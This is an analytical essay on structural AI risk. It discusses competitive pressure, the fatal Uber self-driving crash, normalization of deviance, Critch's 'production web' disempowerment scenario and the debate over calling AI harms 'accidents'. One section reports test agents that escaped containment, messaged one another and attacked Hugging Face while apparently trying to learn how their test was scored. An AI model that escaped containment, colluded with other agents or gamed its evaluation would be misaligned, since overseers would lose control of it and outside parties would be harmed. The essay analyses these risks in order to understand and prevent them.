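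Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that regulators could act too late if people adopted AI very quickly, but when they wrote in 2025 they had seen no sign of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks. One of their examples, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases, which helps explain why hospitals are wary of complex models. The AI Futures Project disputes that adoption will stay slow. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US Census figures showing that AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. This is a fast rise, but the figures count any use of AI, including harmless uses.

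*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay in the same Knight First Amendment Institute series, urges governments to invest heavily in society's ability to withstand misuse and failures, and warns that they may otherwise have to restrict AI in more burdensome ways. Such defenses would limit the damage from a race without slowing it. The historical argument about regulation is still a strong one against fatalism, because it shows that a race to the bottom can end when a government applies the same rule to everyone. But it leaves open whether governments will do this for frontier developers before serious harm occurs.

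### What large companies say about competition

If competition led companies to cut back on safety, one might expect some of them to mention it as a risk. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 large listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks from MIT's AI risk repository, including "competitive dynamics". The companies were the world's 100 largest and a random 100 from the next 900.

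None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 0.9% of the largest 1,000 did, based on a single company in the random sample. By contrast, 41% of the 100 largest acknowledged that AI can discriminate.

A company's silence about competitive pressure is poor evidence that it feels none. About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all, and a company that admitted to cutting tests because of a rival would help anyone who wanted to sue it. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that American companies' annual filings discuss AI mainly in terms of legal and competitive concerns. Companies seem willing to describe competition as a danger to their own business but not to other people. Saeri and colleagues see a similar pattern in their own results, where companies tend to report risks to their finances and neglect risks to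 the public.

The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange, though it includes Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The companies that have spoken most openly about racing, including in this year's calls for pacing, are therefore mostly missing. Saeri and colleagues had also collected most of the documents before Anthropic revised its policy.

### Telling competitive pressure from other causes of haste

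A company may launch a product early because it fears its rivals, because other people would bear most of the harm, or because it overestimates the product's safety. These causes often occur together, but they should lead to different behavior when circumstances change.

| Change | Company fears its rivals | Others bear most of the harm | Company is too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival unexpectedly postpones its launch | Tests for longer | No change | No change |
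| Lawmakers propose the same tests for every developer | Supports the law | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Outside testers find more danger than the company expected | Small change while the rival hurries | Small change | Tests for longer |

The second row uses the same kind of test as the secret ballots in which hockey players voted for compulsory helmets. The results need careful interpretation for AI companies, because a large company may support a law that would burden its smaller rivals more. Companies' private lobbying would be better evidence than their public statements.

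The first row suggests a way to use ordinary business records. Suppose a company normally tests its products for four weeks, and a rival launches a coding model without warning. The company then cuts testing of its own coding model to two weeks but still tests its medical model, which has no close rival, for four. Competition would be the likely cause. If the company cut both to two weeks, a smaller budget or a change of management would be more likely. One such case would prove little, but a few dozen could show how much competition shortens testing on average.

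Experiments can separate the causes more cleanly. Researchers could repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's game with some participants playing alone for a fixed prize and others splitting the prize equally no matter who finished first. If people played much more safely in these versions, the contest would explain the difference. Researchers could also test whether an unsafe move causes the other player to respond by having a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random. They could add harm to outsiders by making a setback cancel a donation to charity.

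The main obstacle to studying racing among real developers is lack of access to their records. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but seldom how long it had planned to test the model or which tests it dropped. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could record the planned and actual length of each test and the reason for any change. If OpenAI's evaluators did the same and both groups published their figures, researchers could compare how the two companies react to each other's launches.

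## How harm arises when nobody intends it

Outsiders seldom see how a developer tests its systems, but investigators learned a good deal about Uber's testing after one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes to prevent new ones and doesn't assign legal blame. The report came out nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and corrects parts of their version of events.

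### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | How the software labeled Herzberg | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Saw nothing in the car's path |
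| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed that it was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Assumed that it was standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed that it was standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Predicted a collision but held back from braking |
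| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it relabeled her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted the usual path for that kind of object, which for vehicles and bicycles usually meant following their lane. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

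Uber's design kept the software from braking hard after it predicted a collision. For one second, the software checked whether the danger was real and left the operator to react, without alerting her. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash completely. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the software's normal maximum from the moment it predicted the collision would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. The true figure would have been higher because real brakes take time to build up force.

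The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But a British research center re-created the crash with a dummy and also found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

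Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

### Uber's test unit

Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience doing so.

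Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's self-driving test cars carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to take notes on how the software performed. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and it gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this change let it put more cars on the road. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that two drivers could cover, and a safety driver emailed the head of the unit to express concern.

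Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

Managers had also received a warning a few days before Herzberg's death, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reports that the warning concerned frequent accidents. The number of accidents alone is weak evidence that Uber's cars drove badly, because other vehicles had hit them in 33 of the 37 earlier self-driving-mode crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted.

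The reasons the unit worked this way are harder to establish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They added that the engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The NTSB gives technical reasons instead. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber said it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

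These explanations came from the companies, so they don't settle the engineers' motives. A Slashdot summary of Business Insider's 2018 investigation describes pressure on engineers to produce a smoother ride for a year-end demonstration. The two accounts are compatible, since a car that brakes unnecessarily is dangerous to the driver behind it and embarrassing in a demonstration. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands had priority, and by December 2018 both systems could run together. The technical obstacle was therefore real, but Uber could have removed it earlier.

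The NTSB did not mention competition or pressure from the chief executive in any of its 19 findings. There is strong evidence about which precautions Uber left out, but much weaker evidence about how much competition contributed to those omissions.

### The crash as accident, misuse and structure

Each of the three descriptions of AI risk picks out something different in the crash and suggests a different remedy.

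| Description | What it picks out | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Software that lost track of a pedestrian and held back from braking | Better software, with Volvo's emergency braking left on |
| Misuse | An operator who broke the rule on phones | Closer supervision, discipline and prosecution |
| Structure | Companies testing on public roads under pressure to show progress, with few binding rules | The same safety review for every company |

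"Accident" describes the crash best. Uber didn't intend the car to hit anyone, and the changes it made afterwards would probably have saved Herzberg. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, nevertheless objected to the word "accident" because he thought everything about the crash had been predictable except its time and place.

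The crash wasn't misuse in the usual sense, because Vasquez broke a rule but didn't want to hurt anyone. Still, the criminal case centered on an individual offender, as it would for misuse. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had once taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so they passed the case to a neighboring county. In March 2019 the prosecutor there found no basis for criminal charges against the company and, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), gave no further reasons. But in 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

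The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. It cited research showing that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. A more reliable machine can worsen the problem, because the operator has less reason to expect trouble. Punishing one operator does little about this. Uber later addressed it directly by adding a second operator and a camera system that sounds an alert when the driver looks away.

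The NTSB recommended the structural remedy, although it didn't cite competition as a reason. It asked federal regulators to require a safety assessment from every company that tests self-driving cars, and to evaluate those assessments. The assessments were voluntary at the time, and sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Arizona to review each company's safety plan before allowing tests. If every company has to show how it will keep its operators attentive, a company that pays for a second operator is at less of a disadvantage to its rivals.

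Herzberg's death is a weak example of structural risk under the counterfactual test, because Uber could probably have prevented it on its own by keeping the second operator. The structural description is more useful for the broader question of how likely it was that some company's test car would kill someone while dozens of developers were testing under weak rules.

### How unsafe practice becomes normal

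Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. Landsberg suggested that the company had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger* and called it the normalization of deviance. When people depart slightly from safe practice and nothing bad happens, they come to see the departure as normal, and the next departure starts from that new standard.

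A run of successes is some evidence of safety, but it is often weaker than it seems, and an organization that treats it as proof will be overconfident. Suppose engineers think a shortcut is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. The chance of disaster on each launch is 0.1% if the shortcut is harmless and 2% if it is dangerous. Then 24 launches go well. The chance of that record is 98% with a harmless shortcut and 62% with a dangerous one, so the engineers should lower their estimate that the shortcut is dangerous only from 50% to 39%.

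*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are at risk of the same drift. It uses three earlier disasters to identify four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, an internal division of labor that keeps warnings from decision-makers, and outside oversight that loses its independence.

*Challenger* illustrates the first two. On several flights before 1986, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and they took each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might cause the seals to fail. The launch had already been delayed several times, and managers in effect asked the engineers to prove that launching was unsafe, rather than asking for proof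 that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how information can fail to reach the people who need it. Operators had become used to handling small faults informally because they couldn't treat every one as a crisis. Their practice had moved away from the written procedures, and nobody systematically analyzed the faults. When a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

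The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, illustrate weak oversight. Boeing had modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one because this was a faster and cheaper way to compete with a new Airbus model. The modified plane needed software that could push its nose down, and Boeing gradually gave this software more power while letting it depend on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the federal regulator, whose managers overruled some of its engineers.

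A commercial rival was central only in Boeing's case. Drift can therefore happen without competition, and an organization that notices it may be able to stop it alone. Drift becomes a structural risk when competition keeps an organization from returning to safer practice unless its rivals do so too.

### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Barkett and colleagues believe that all four causes now affect AI developers at once. Their three historical cases support the claim that competent, well-meaning people can drift into disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that the cases don't show how often drift ends in failure, since they chose only disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly. Other organizations may have worked under the same pressures for decades without a catastrophe, and a sample of failures can't show how many did.

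Their evidence about AI is even weaker. They write that people who argue for caution at AI developers now carry the burden of proof, just as the engineers did before the *Challenger* launch. The works they cite for this include *Racing to the Precipice*, which is a mathematical model, and a book from 2014. Neither can show how a company decides today whether to release a model. Minutes of release meetings could show this, but companies don't publish them.

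The evidence that warnings get lost is more direct. Several safety researchers have left leading developers and said publicly that their employers had put products before safety. They know the companies from inside, but people who resign in protest may have seen the worst or judged it most harshly, and colleagues who stayed might give a different account.

The claim about oversight only partly fits AI developers. They mostly set and enforce their own safety rules, as Boeing's employees largely certified their own aircraft. But Boeing's regulator had once been more independent, whereas no regulator ever had comparable control over frontier AI, so there was less oversight to erode. The word "deviance" also fits only partly. NASA had rules its managers could depart from, but in a young industry a careless practice may become the first standard, so nobody would see it as a departure.

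Barkett and colleagues acknowledge these limits, writing that "consistency is not proof". They note that a company that rewrites its safety policy may be drifting or may be learning, and propose checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Anthropic's 2026 revision would count towards drift, because the company justified it partly by its rivals' actions. OpenAI's pauses in training that summer would count towards learning, because they followed incidents. However, the pauses changed what OpenAI did rather than its written policy, and two examples can't establish a trend.

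Some of the paper's remedies make sense even if the comparison is only partly right. A developer could widen a model's release only after someone had produced evidence that it was safe, instead of proceeding unless someone proved it was dangerous. It could also give the authority to stop a release to people who don't report to those responsible for shipping it. At Uber, such a person might have asked for evidence that one operator was enough.

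### Harm across a whole economy

Drift takes place inside one organization, but Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has tried to describe harmful processes that would continue whichever organizations took part. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), he calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it doesn't depend on who carries it out, and "robust" if it tends to continue when somebody disturbs it. The race between hockey players to play without helmets is a small example, because it would continue if one player were replaced.

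Critch's main example is an imagined future he calls the production web. It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software is so good that companies soon let it run whole departments, and companies that refuse to do so fall behind. Highly automated companies make deals faster with each other than with human-run ones, so they increasingly trade among themselves. In time they can supply one another with materials, energy, machines and software, and no longer need human workers.

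At first, people enjoy plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court or regulator that the companies are doing harm. The companies' dealings have also become too fast and complicated to audit, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve human interests. By the time people are sure the companies don't, everyone depends on them. The companies go on using up land, water and air until humans can no longer survive.

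Critch tells the story in several versions. Companies automate managers first in one and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same, so he blames the process rather than any particular company or invention. Because he wrote the versions himself, their agreement illustrates what he means by robustness but isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later classified large-scale risks from AI in *TASRA* (2023). They distinguish six types of harm by whose actions cause it, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. In two types, criminals or states use AI as a weapon. In another, a developer knowingly accepts harm to society as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Two more cover systems whose effects turn out larger or worse than their makers expected. The production web belongs to the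 remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", in which many people build or use the technology and no one in particular is accountable for the result.

This classification separates two situations that people might both call unintended. A company that knows its product pollutes and sells it anyway doesn't want the pollution, but it has made a choice that others can blame it for. When a thousand companies each automate one more decision, it may be impossible to find a comparable choice. Critch and Russell's type is narrower than structural risk in one respect, because a race between two developers can be structural even though everyone knows who is racing.

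### Whether the story needs misaligned systems

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, was among those who questioned the production web. Systems that really served their owners would warn them about the coming danger and help them avoid it. The disaster therefore seems to require either misaligned systems, in which case the familiar problem of controlling AI explains it, or owners who see the danger and, for no clear reason, fail to agree on a way out.

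Critch's story contains misalignment. The companies' real goals lie in opaque software that developers trained for profitable business, and these goals turn out not to include human survival. But Critch argues that a system can serve its own users faithfully and still contribute to a result that users as a whole don't want.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that 100 automated companies share a water supply. Each can earn its owners 10 by pumping more, but this causes 20 of damage, spread equally over the owners of all 100. A perfectly loyal system would tell its owners that pumping more earns them 10 and costs them 0.2, but that if every company does it, each group of owners loses a net 10. Even knowing this, each group still gains by pumping more, whatever the others do.

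This answers the first half of the objection but not the second. The same loyal systems could advise all the owners to support a law that limits pumping, and could also help draft and enforce it. Governments have stopped many kinds of pollution with much poorer advice. Critch gives some reasons why governments might fail here, such as the speed of the companies, the lack of usable records and the popularity of cheap goods. Kulveit and colleagues add another in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is that companies can spend part of their profits on influencing politics.

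These reasons make it believable that governments would act late, or that people would lose much of their say over the economy. They are less convincing for the last stage of the scenario, when everyone can see that survival is at stake and that the owners themselves will die. For the scenario to get that far without misaligned systems, people would have to lose the power to stop the companies before they agreed that they needed to.

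### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's report, which Barkett and colleagues cite, documents that the agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

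This was an accident in the usual sense, because OpenAI hadn't intended the agents to act as they did. The obvious remedies are stronger containment, closer monitoring and tests that give agents less reason to look for a way around the task. Critch and Russell's classification includes harms that are larger than the makers expected, such as a leak from a laboratory. This accident resembles those harms on a much smaller scale.

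The agents' attack on Hugging Face is harder to call misuse. OpenAI deliberately had the agents practice hacking, but the published findings don't describe anyone who wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Vetting customers would not have helped, because the agents were still being tested. Limits on which hacking abilities a company tests, and under what conditions, might have helped.

The case for calling the incident structural is incomplete. There was an externality, because OpenAI ran the test and another company suffered the intrusion. Barkett and colleagues also cite the incident in support of their argument about false confidence. But the escape shows that containment failed without showing why it was too weak. Blaming competition would require evidence that OpenAI had, for example, shortened its checks on the test environment to keep up with a rival. The findings that METR and OpenAI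 have published so far establish what the agents did but don't include such evidence.

The large number of agents doesn't make the incident structural by Shah and colleagues' definition either. OpenAI alone ran the agents and their environment, so better containment could have prevented the attack whatever its competitors were doing.

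## The argument that "accident" and "misuse" hide responsibility

Some people would say that calling the Hugging Face intrusion an accident understates OpenAI's responsibility. Krueger made this complaint about AI risk in general in 2023, in the same post where he called most existential risk from AI structural. He thinks that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse overlook those who develop and release the technology, and he asked others to stop making the distinction without suitable caveats.

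The post is short and informal, but its argument has roughly four premises:

1. Companies recklessly deploy any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless regulation stops them.
2. People who call a harm an accident suggest that nobody could have foreseen it.
3. People who call a harm misuse suggest that somebody wanted it.
4. Most AI catastrophes would be harms that somebody should have foreseen but nobody wanted.

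If these claims are true, neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits most AI catastrophes, and anyone who has only these two words will misjudge who is to blame. Krueger argues that developers can't escape blame by pointing to their good intentions or by saying that they failed to predict the particular way a system went wrong. He thinks that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

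The risks from such bargains add up. If ten executives each accept an independent 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a fortune, the chance of a catastrophe is almost 10%, although none of them wanted one.

Many readers replied that "accident" can simply mean a result that nobody deliberately chose. Krueger doubted that people usually use it this way, but he added a note saying that he mainly objects to treating the two words as a dichotomy. This makes his argument easier to defend, because a pair of words can leave something out even if each word is harmless by itself.

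### How common recklessness is

Krueger doesn't give evidence that companies are reckless by default, but the history of steamboats and mines supports the claim. So does the fact that a developer can lose only what it owns, which weakens its financial incentive to prevent harm.

The record of frontier developers is more mixed. OpenAI paused training and Anthropic restricted access to a new model, which companies that were reckless by default would probably not have done. The premise is therefore a plausible description of the incentives, but it hasn't been shown to describe what developers usually do.

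A weaker version of the argument could still hold. If only a third of serious harms came from developers who ignored a danger they knew about, people would still need a way to describe such cases.

### Whether people blame anyone for accidents

Most of the objections concerned the claim that "accident" excuses people. In the comments on Krueger's post, the researcher John Wentworth wrote that the word makes him think of an obvious risk that nobody reduced, since that is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. When the word describes a problem with a product that a company has released, he hears it almost as an accusation, because it leads people to ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. He agreed that the word excuses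 people in other situations.

Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame in its report. He also imagined a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. The word "accidentally" sounds natural there, even though anyone could have foreseen the crash.

Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, noted that people in aviation call crashes accidents, although they know that some planes will crash and take the danger very seriously. They use the word roughly as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson does, for a loss that nobody planned or wanted. In 2016, a news agency advised against using "accident" where someone may have been negligent. Merriam-Webster declined to follow this advice and pointed out that its legal dictionary includes accidents caused by carelessness.

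These examples show that people can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, but the word may still reduce how much they blame. Byrnes discussed a child who breaks a vase and pleads that it was an accident. He expects the parents to accept this but still blame the child for not being more careful. He also reads the plea as a request for much less blame than the child would deserve for breaking the vase on purpose. Olivier Coutu, who had raised the example, concluded that people shouldn't use the word when they don't want to reduce the blame, as with sloppy AI safety work.

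Whether the word "accident" reduces blame depends on which developers are being compared. A developer that caused a disaster by skipping a test deserves less blame than one that wanted the disaster, and a listener can correctly infer this from the word. But the listener can't infer from it that the developer also deserves more blame than one that ran every test and was unlucky.

Krueger called Shah's remark a good point but raised a different worry. He thinks "accident" leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing them to be less careful. This is hard to reconcile with his original complaint, because someone who demands more care from developers has not excused them, though they may have overlooked the competitive pressure. The word could mislead different people in each way, but Krueger would need to show which mistake is more common.

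Rob Bensinger suggested that the real problem with "accident" is that it sounds minor, since people also use it for a broken plate. He was wary of replacing it with "recklessness" because researchers who didn't feel reckless might decide that the warning was about somebody else.

### The campaign against "accident" on the road

Road safety campaigners have made much the same argument as Krueger for decades. In 1997 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration stopped using "accident" in its publications and speeches. Its proclamation, reproduced on an Arizona cycling-law site in *Was that an accident, or a crash?*, calls crashes predictable and preventable and says "accident" makes them seem beyond human control. By 2016 at least 28 state transportation departments had moved away from the word, according to *It's No Accident* (Richtel, 2016). That year the Associated Press began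 advising reporters to avoid it when someone claims or proves negligence. A flyer from California's transportation department (Caltrans, 2025) recommends "crash", partly because that word encourages people to hold those responsible to account.

The history of the word "accident" gives Krueger some support. The historian Peter Norton told Richtel that companies began to speak of accidents in the early 1900s, when they wanted to avoid paying for the care of injured workers. They invented a cartoon worker, Otto Nobetter, whose carelessness got him crushed, burned and blown up. In the 1920s car manufacturers and insurers adopted the word to shift attention from cars to reckless drivers. According to Norton, it came to excuse the drivers as well only later.

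In this account, the word "accident" helped companies by shifting blame to careless individuals, and at first it didn't make the harm seem like nobody's fault. Something similar could happen with AI if the public blamed one engineer for a disaster and ignored the managers who set the deadline.

Saying "crash" instead of "accident" doesn't necessarily correct this. Richtel reports that almost all crashes stem from driver behavior, and that only about 6% are due to vehicle faults, weather and other factors. Someone who learns only this may demand better drivers and never ask why the road was so wide or the speed limit so high. PBOT, the transportation bureau of Portland, Oregon, takes a broader view and holds that "accident" excuses both the driver and the local transportation agency, which opens its own conduct to question.

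### What the public understands by the word

Girasek (1999), in *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, tested the campaigners' assumptions in a 1996 telephone survey of 943 American adults. Interviewers told respondents that "accident" covered falls, drownings, fires and poisonings as well as car crashes, then asked what they usually thought when they heard the word.

| What respondents usually thought had happened | Share |
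|---|---|
| Somebody could have prevented it | 83% |
| Nobody could have predicted it | 71% |
| Fate controlled it | 26% |
| Somebody did it on purpose | 4% |

These answers support only part of Krueger's premise. Most respondents (71%) associated accidents with events that nobody could have predicted, but more (83%) thought that people could have prevented them. Since these shares add up to 154%, at least 54% of respondents must have given both answers.

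The two answers can be consistent. A driver knows that drinking makes a crash more likely without knowing on which night it will happen. Girasek suggests that safety professionals think about whole populations, in which injuries follow predictable patterns, while other people think about individual cases, in which they don't. Krueger makes a similar point when he refuses to excuse developers who didn't predict a particular failure. Many people who use the word "accident" may already agree with him.

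The survey has limits. Only 35% of eligible households took part, and the answers are now thirty years old. Girasek also didn't ask about blame, and someone might think an event was preventable and still hold nobody responsible for it.

Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?*, later reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. In each, a majority of respondents (56% to 89%) considered such events preventable even though the researchers had used the word "accident". Two of the studies replaced "accident" with "injury" and found no difference in whether people thought the events were preventable. Girasek concludes that the campaign is based more on conviction than on evidence.

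She had also warned in 1999 that persuading people that injuries are preventable might make them less sympathetic to those who get hurt. Some research she cites suggests that people are less willing to pay for government programs when they think the victims could have protected themselves. Encouraging people to assign more blame may therefore weaken support for measures that would protect everyone.

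### Experiments with news reports

In an experiment published in 2019, Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues measured how 999 people assigned blame after reading one of three versions of a news report about a car hitting a pedestrian. According to Gizmodo, one version described an "accident" in which a car struck a pedestrian in dark clothing. Another described a "crash" in which a driver struck a pedestrian. The third added a paragraph about the rising number of pedestrian deaths on a fast road with few streetlights.

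Hannigan (2021) reports in *Research: News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* that readers of the "crash" version were much less likely to blame the pedestrian. When readers also learned about the road, they moved some of the blame to its design. The wording alone had no visible effect on what they wanted done. Gizmodo reports that 85.3% of readers of the "accident" version supported changes to the road, compared with 85.2% of readers of the "crash" version and 93.4% of those who learned about the road.

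Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people. The first version used *Unfall*, the German word for "accident", and had a car hit the pedestrian. The second used the word for "collision" and had a driver hit him. The third added that the street had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit and that cars had repeatedly hit people. The top three rows show how readers divided the blame on average, and the other rows show the share of readers who agreed.

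| | "Accident", car hits pedestrian | "Collision", driver hits pedestrian | "Collision" with facts about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame on the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Blame on the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Blame on other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| A convicted driver should lose the license | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| The city should teach pedestrians to cross safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
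| The police should check drivers more often | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| The city should redesign the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The new wording moved about 5 percentage points of the blame from the pedestrian to the driver. Adding the facts reduced the pedestrian's share by another 11 points and increased the blame on both the driver and other factors. As in the American experiment, wording alone didn't significantly change which remedies people supported. Readers given the facts were more supportive of police checks and less supportive of lessons for pedestrians. According to the article's summary, support for structural measures also rose, but the article's tests don't show a statistically significant rise in support for redesigning the street.

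Neither experiment isolates the effect of the word "accident". The American "accident" version also mentioned dark clothing, which gives a reader a reason to blame the pedestrian. The German researchers replaced *Unfall*, but they also changed several verbs and named the driver. They left the phrase "accident site" in every version and asked all participants who was responsible for the "accident". The word may therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the 5 points.

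The larger shift in the German experiment isn't purely an effect of language either. If drivers often speed on a street, that is evidence about the driver, and readers who learn it can reasonably change their minds. The third version also left out the claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian, and it explained that the pedestrian was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, while the other versions gave no reason for him to be on the road.

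For AI, the experiments suggest that people who want the public to notice competitive pressure should describe it. A journalist could report, for example, that a developer cut its testing from four weeks to two after a rival's launch. Readers would probably learn more from this than from seeing "disaster" in place of "accident". Researchers could easily check this by giving different readers versions of the report that differ only in the noun or only in the testing history.

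### Whether the distinction is useful anyway

A word with misleading associations may still be worth keeping if it marks an important difference. Byrnes finds "accident" useful for telling newcomers that an AI disaster could happen without anyone wanting it. He asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with a phrase such as "incident that the people who ran the system did not specifically want".

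Krueger prefers people to spell out what they mean, but he thinks this phrase would cause confusion, because writers who say "accident" often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the harm. He also objected that the phrase assumes a single AI system that somebody switches on, which leaves out many other ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

Bensinger considers the distinction between accident and misuse natural, even if the terms are not ideal. If someone tries to become dictator with an AI system but can't control it, Bensinger would call the outcome an accident, because a person's aims hardly matter if the system doesn't pursue them. This makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what kind of failure to prevent. It is less satisfactory for assigning blame, since the would-be dictator meant to do great harm and may also have ignored the danger of losing control.

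Krueger asked Bensinger what he meant by "intend". A developer might seek an outcome, or might only know that it was likely. Byrnes's phrase groups developers who knew with those who had no idea. Krueger holds that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

The discussion came closest to agreement over a hypothetical war in which two countries each order a powerful AI system to win, and the systems kill everyone in the crossfire. Byrnes didn't want to call this an accident, because each system did what its designers had asked. He didn't want to call it misuse either, because the countries were not necessarily villains. He concluded that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for such risks, which is the part of the argument Krueger cares about most.

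They still disagreed about how often such cases matter. Krueger thought it odd to say that the designers intended a war that killed everyone, and suggested that intentions are always incomplete descriptions of what people want. Byrnes regarded this as an edge case, since an AI system that seized power and killed everyone would clearly be doing something its designers never wanted. Byrnes's distinction will seem clearer to someone who expects that kind of disaster than to someone who expects wars and competition between companies.

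"Misuse" attracted less criticism. Evan Murphy, another commenter, thought it was still a good description of people using an obedient AI system for bad ends. Krueger uses the word rather narrowly, to mean that the developers themselves had wicked aims. In most of the literature, the person misusing the system is a customer or a thief. That usage can hide responsibility in a different way. If a company releases a model that it knows will help people make nerve agents, and a customer then makes one, "misuse" accurately describes what the customer did but leaves out the company's role.

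### The grades between intent and bad luck

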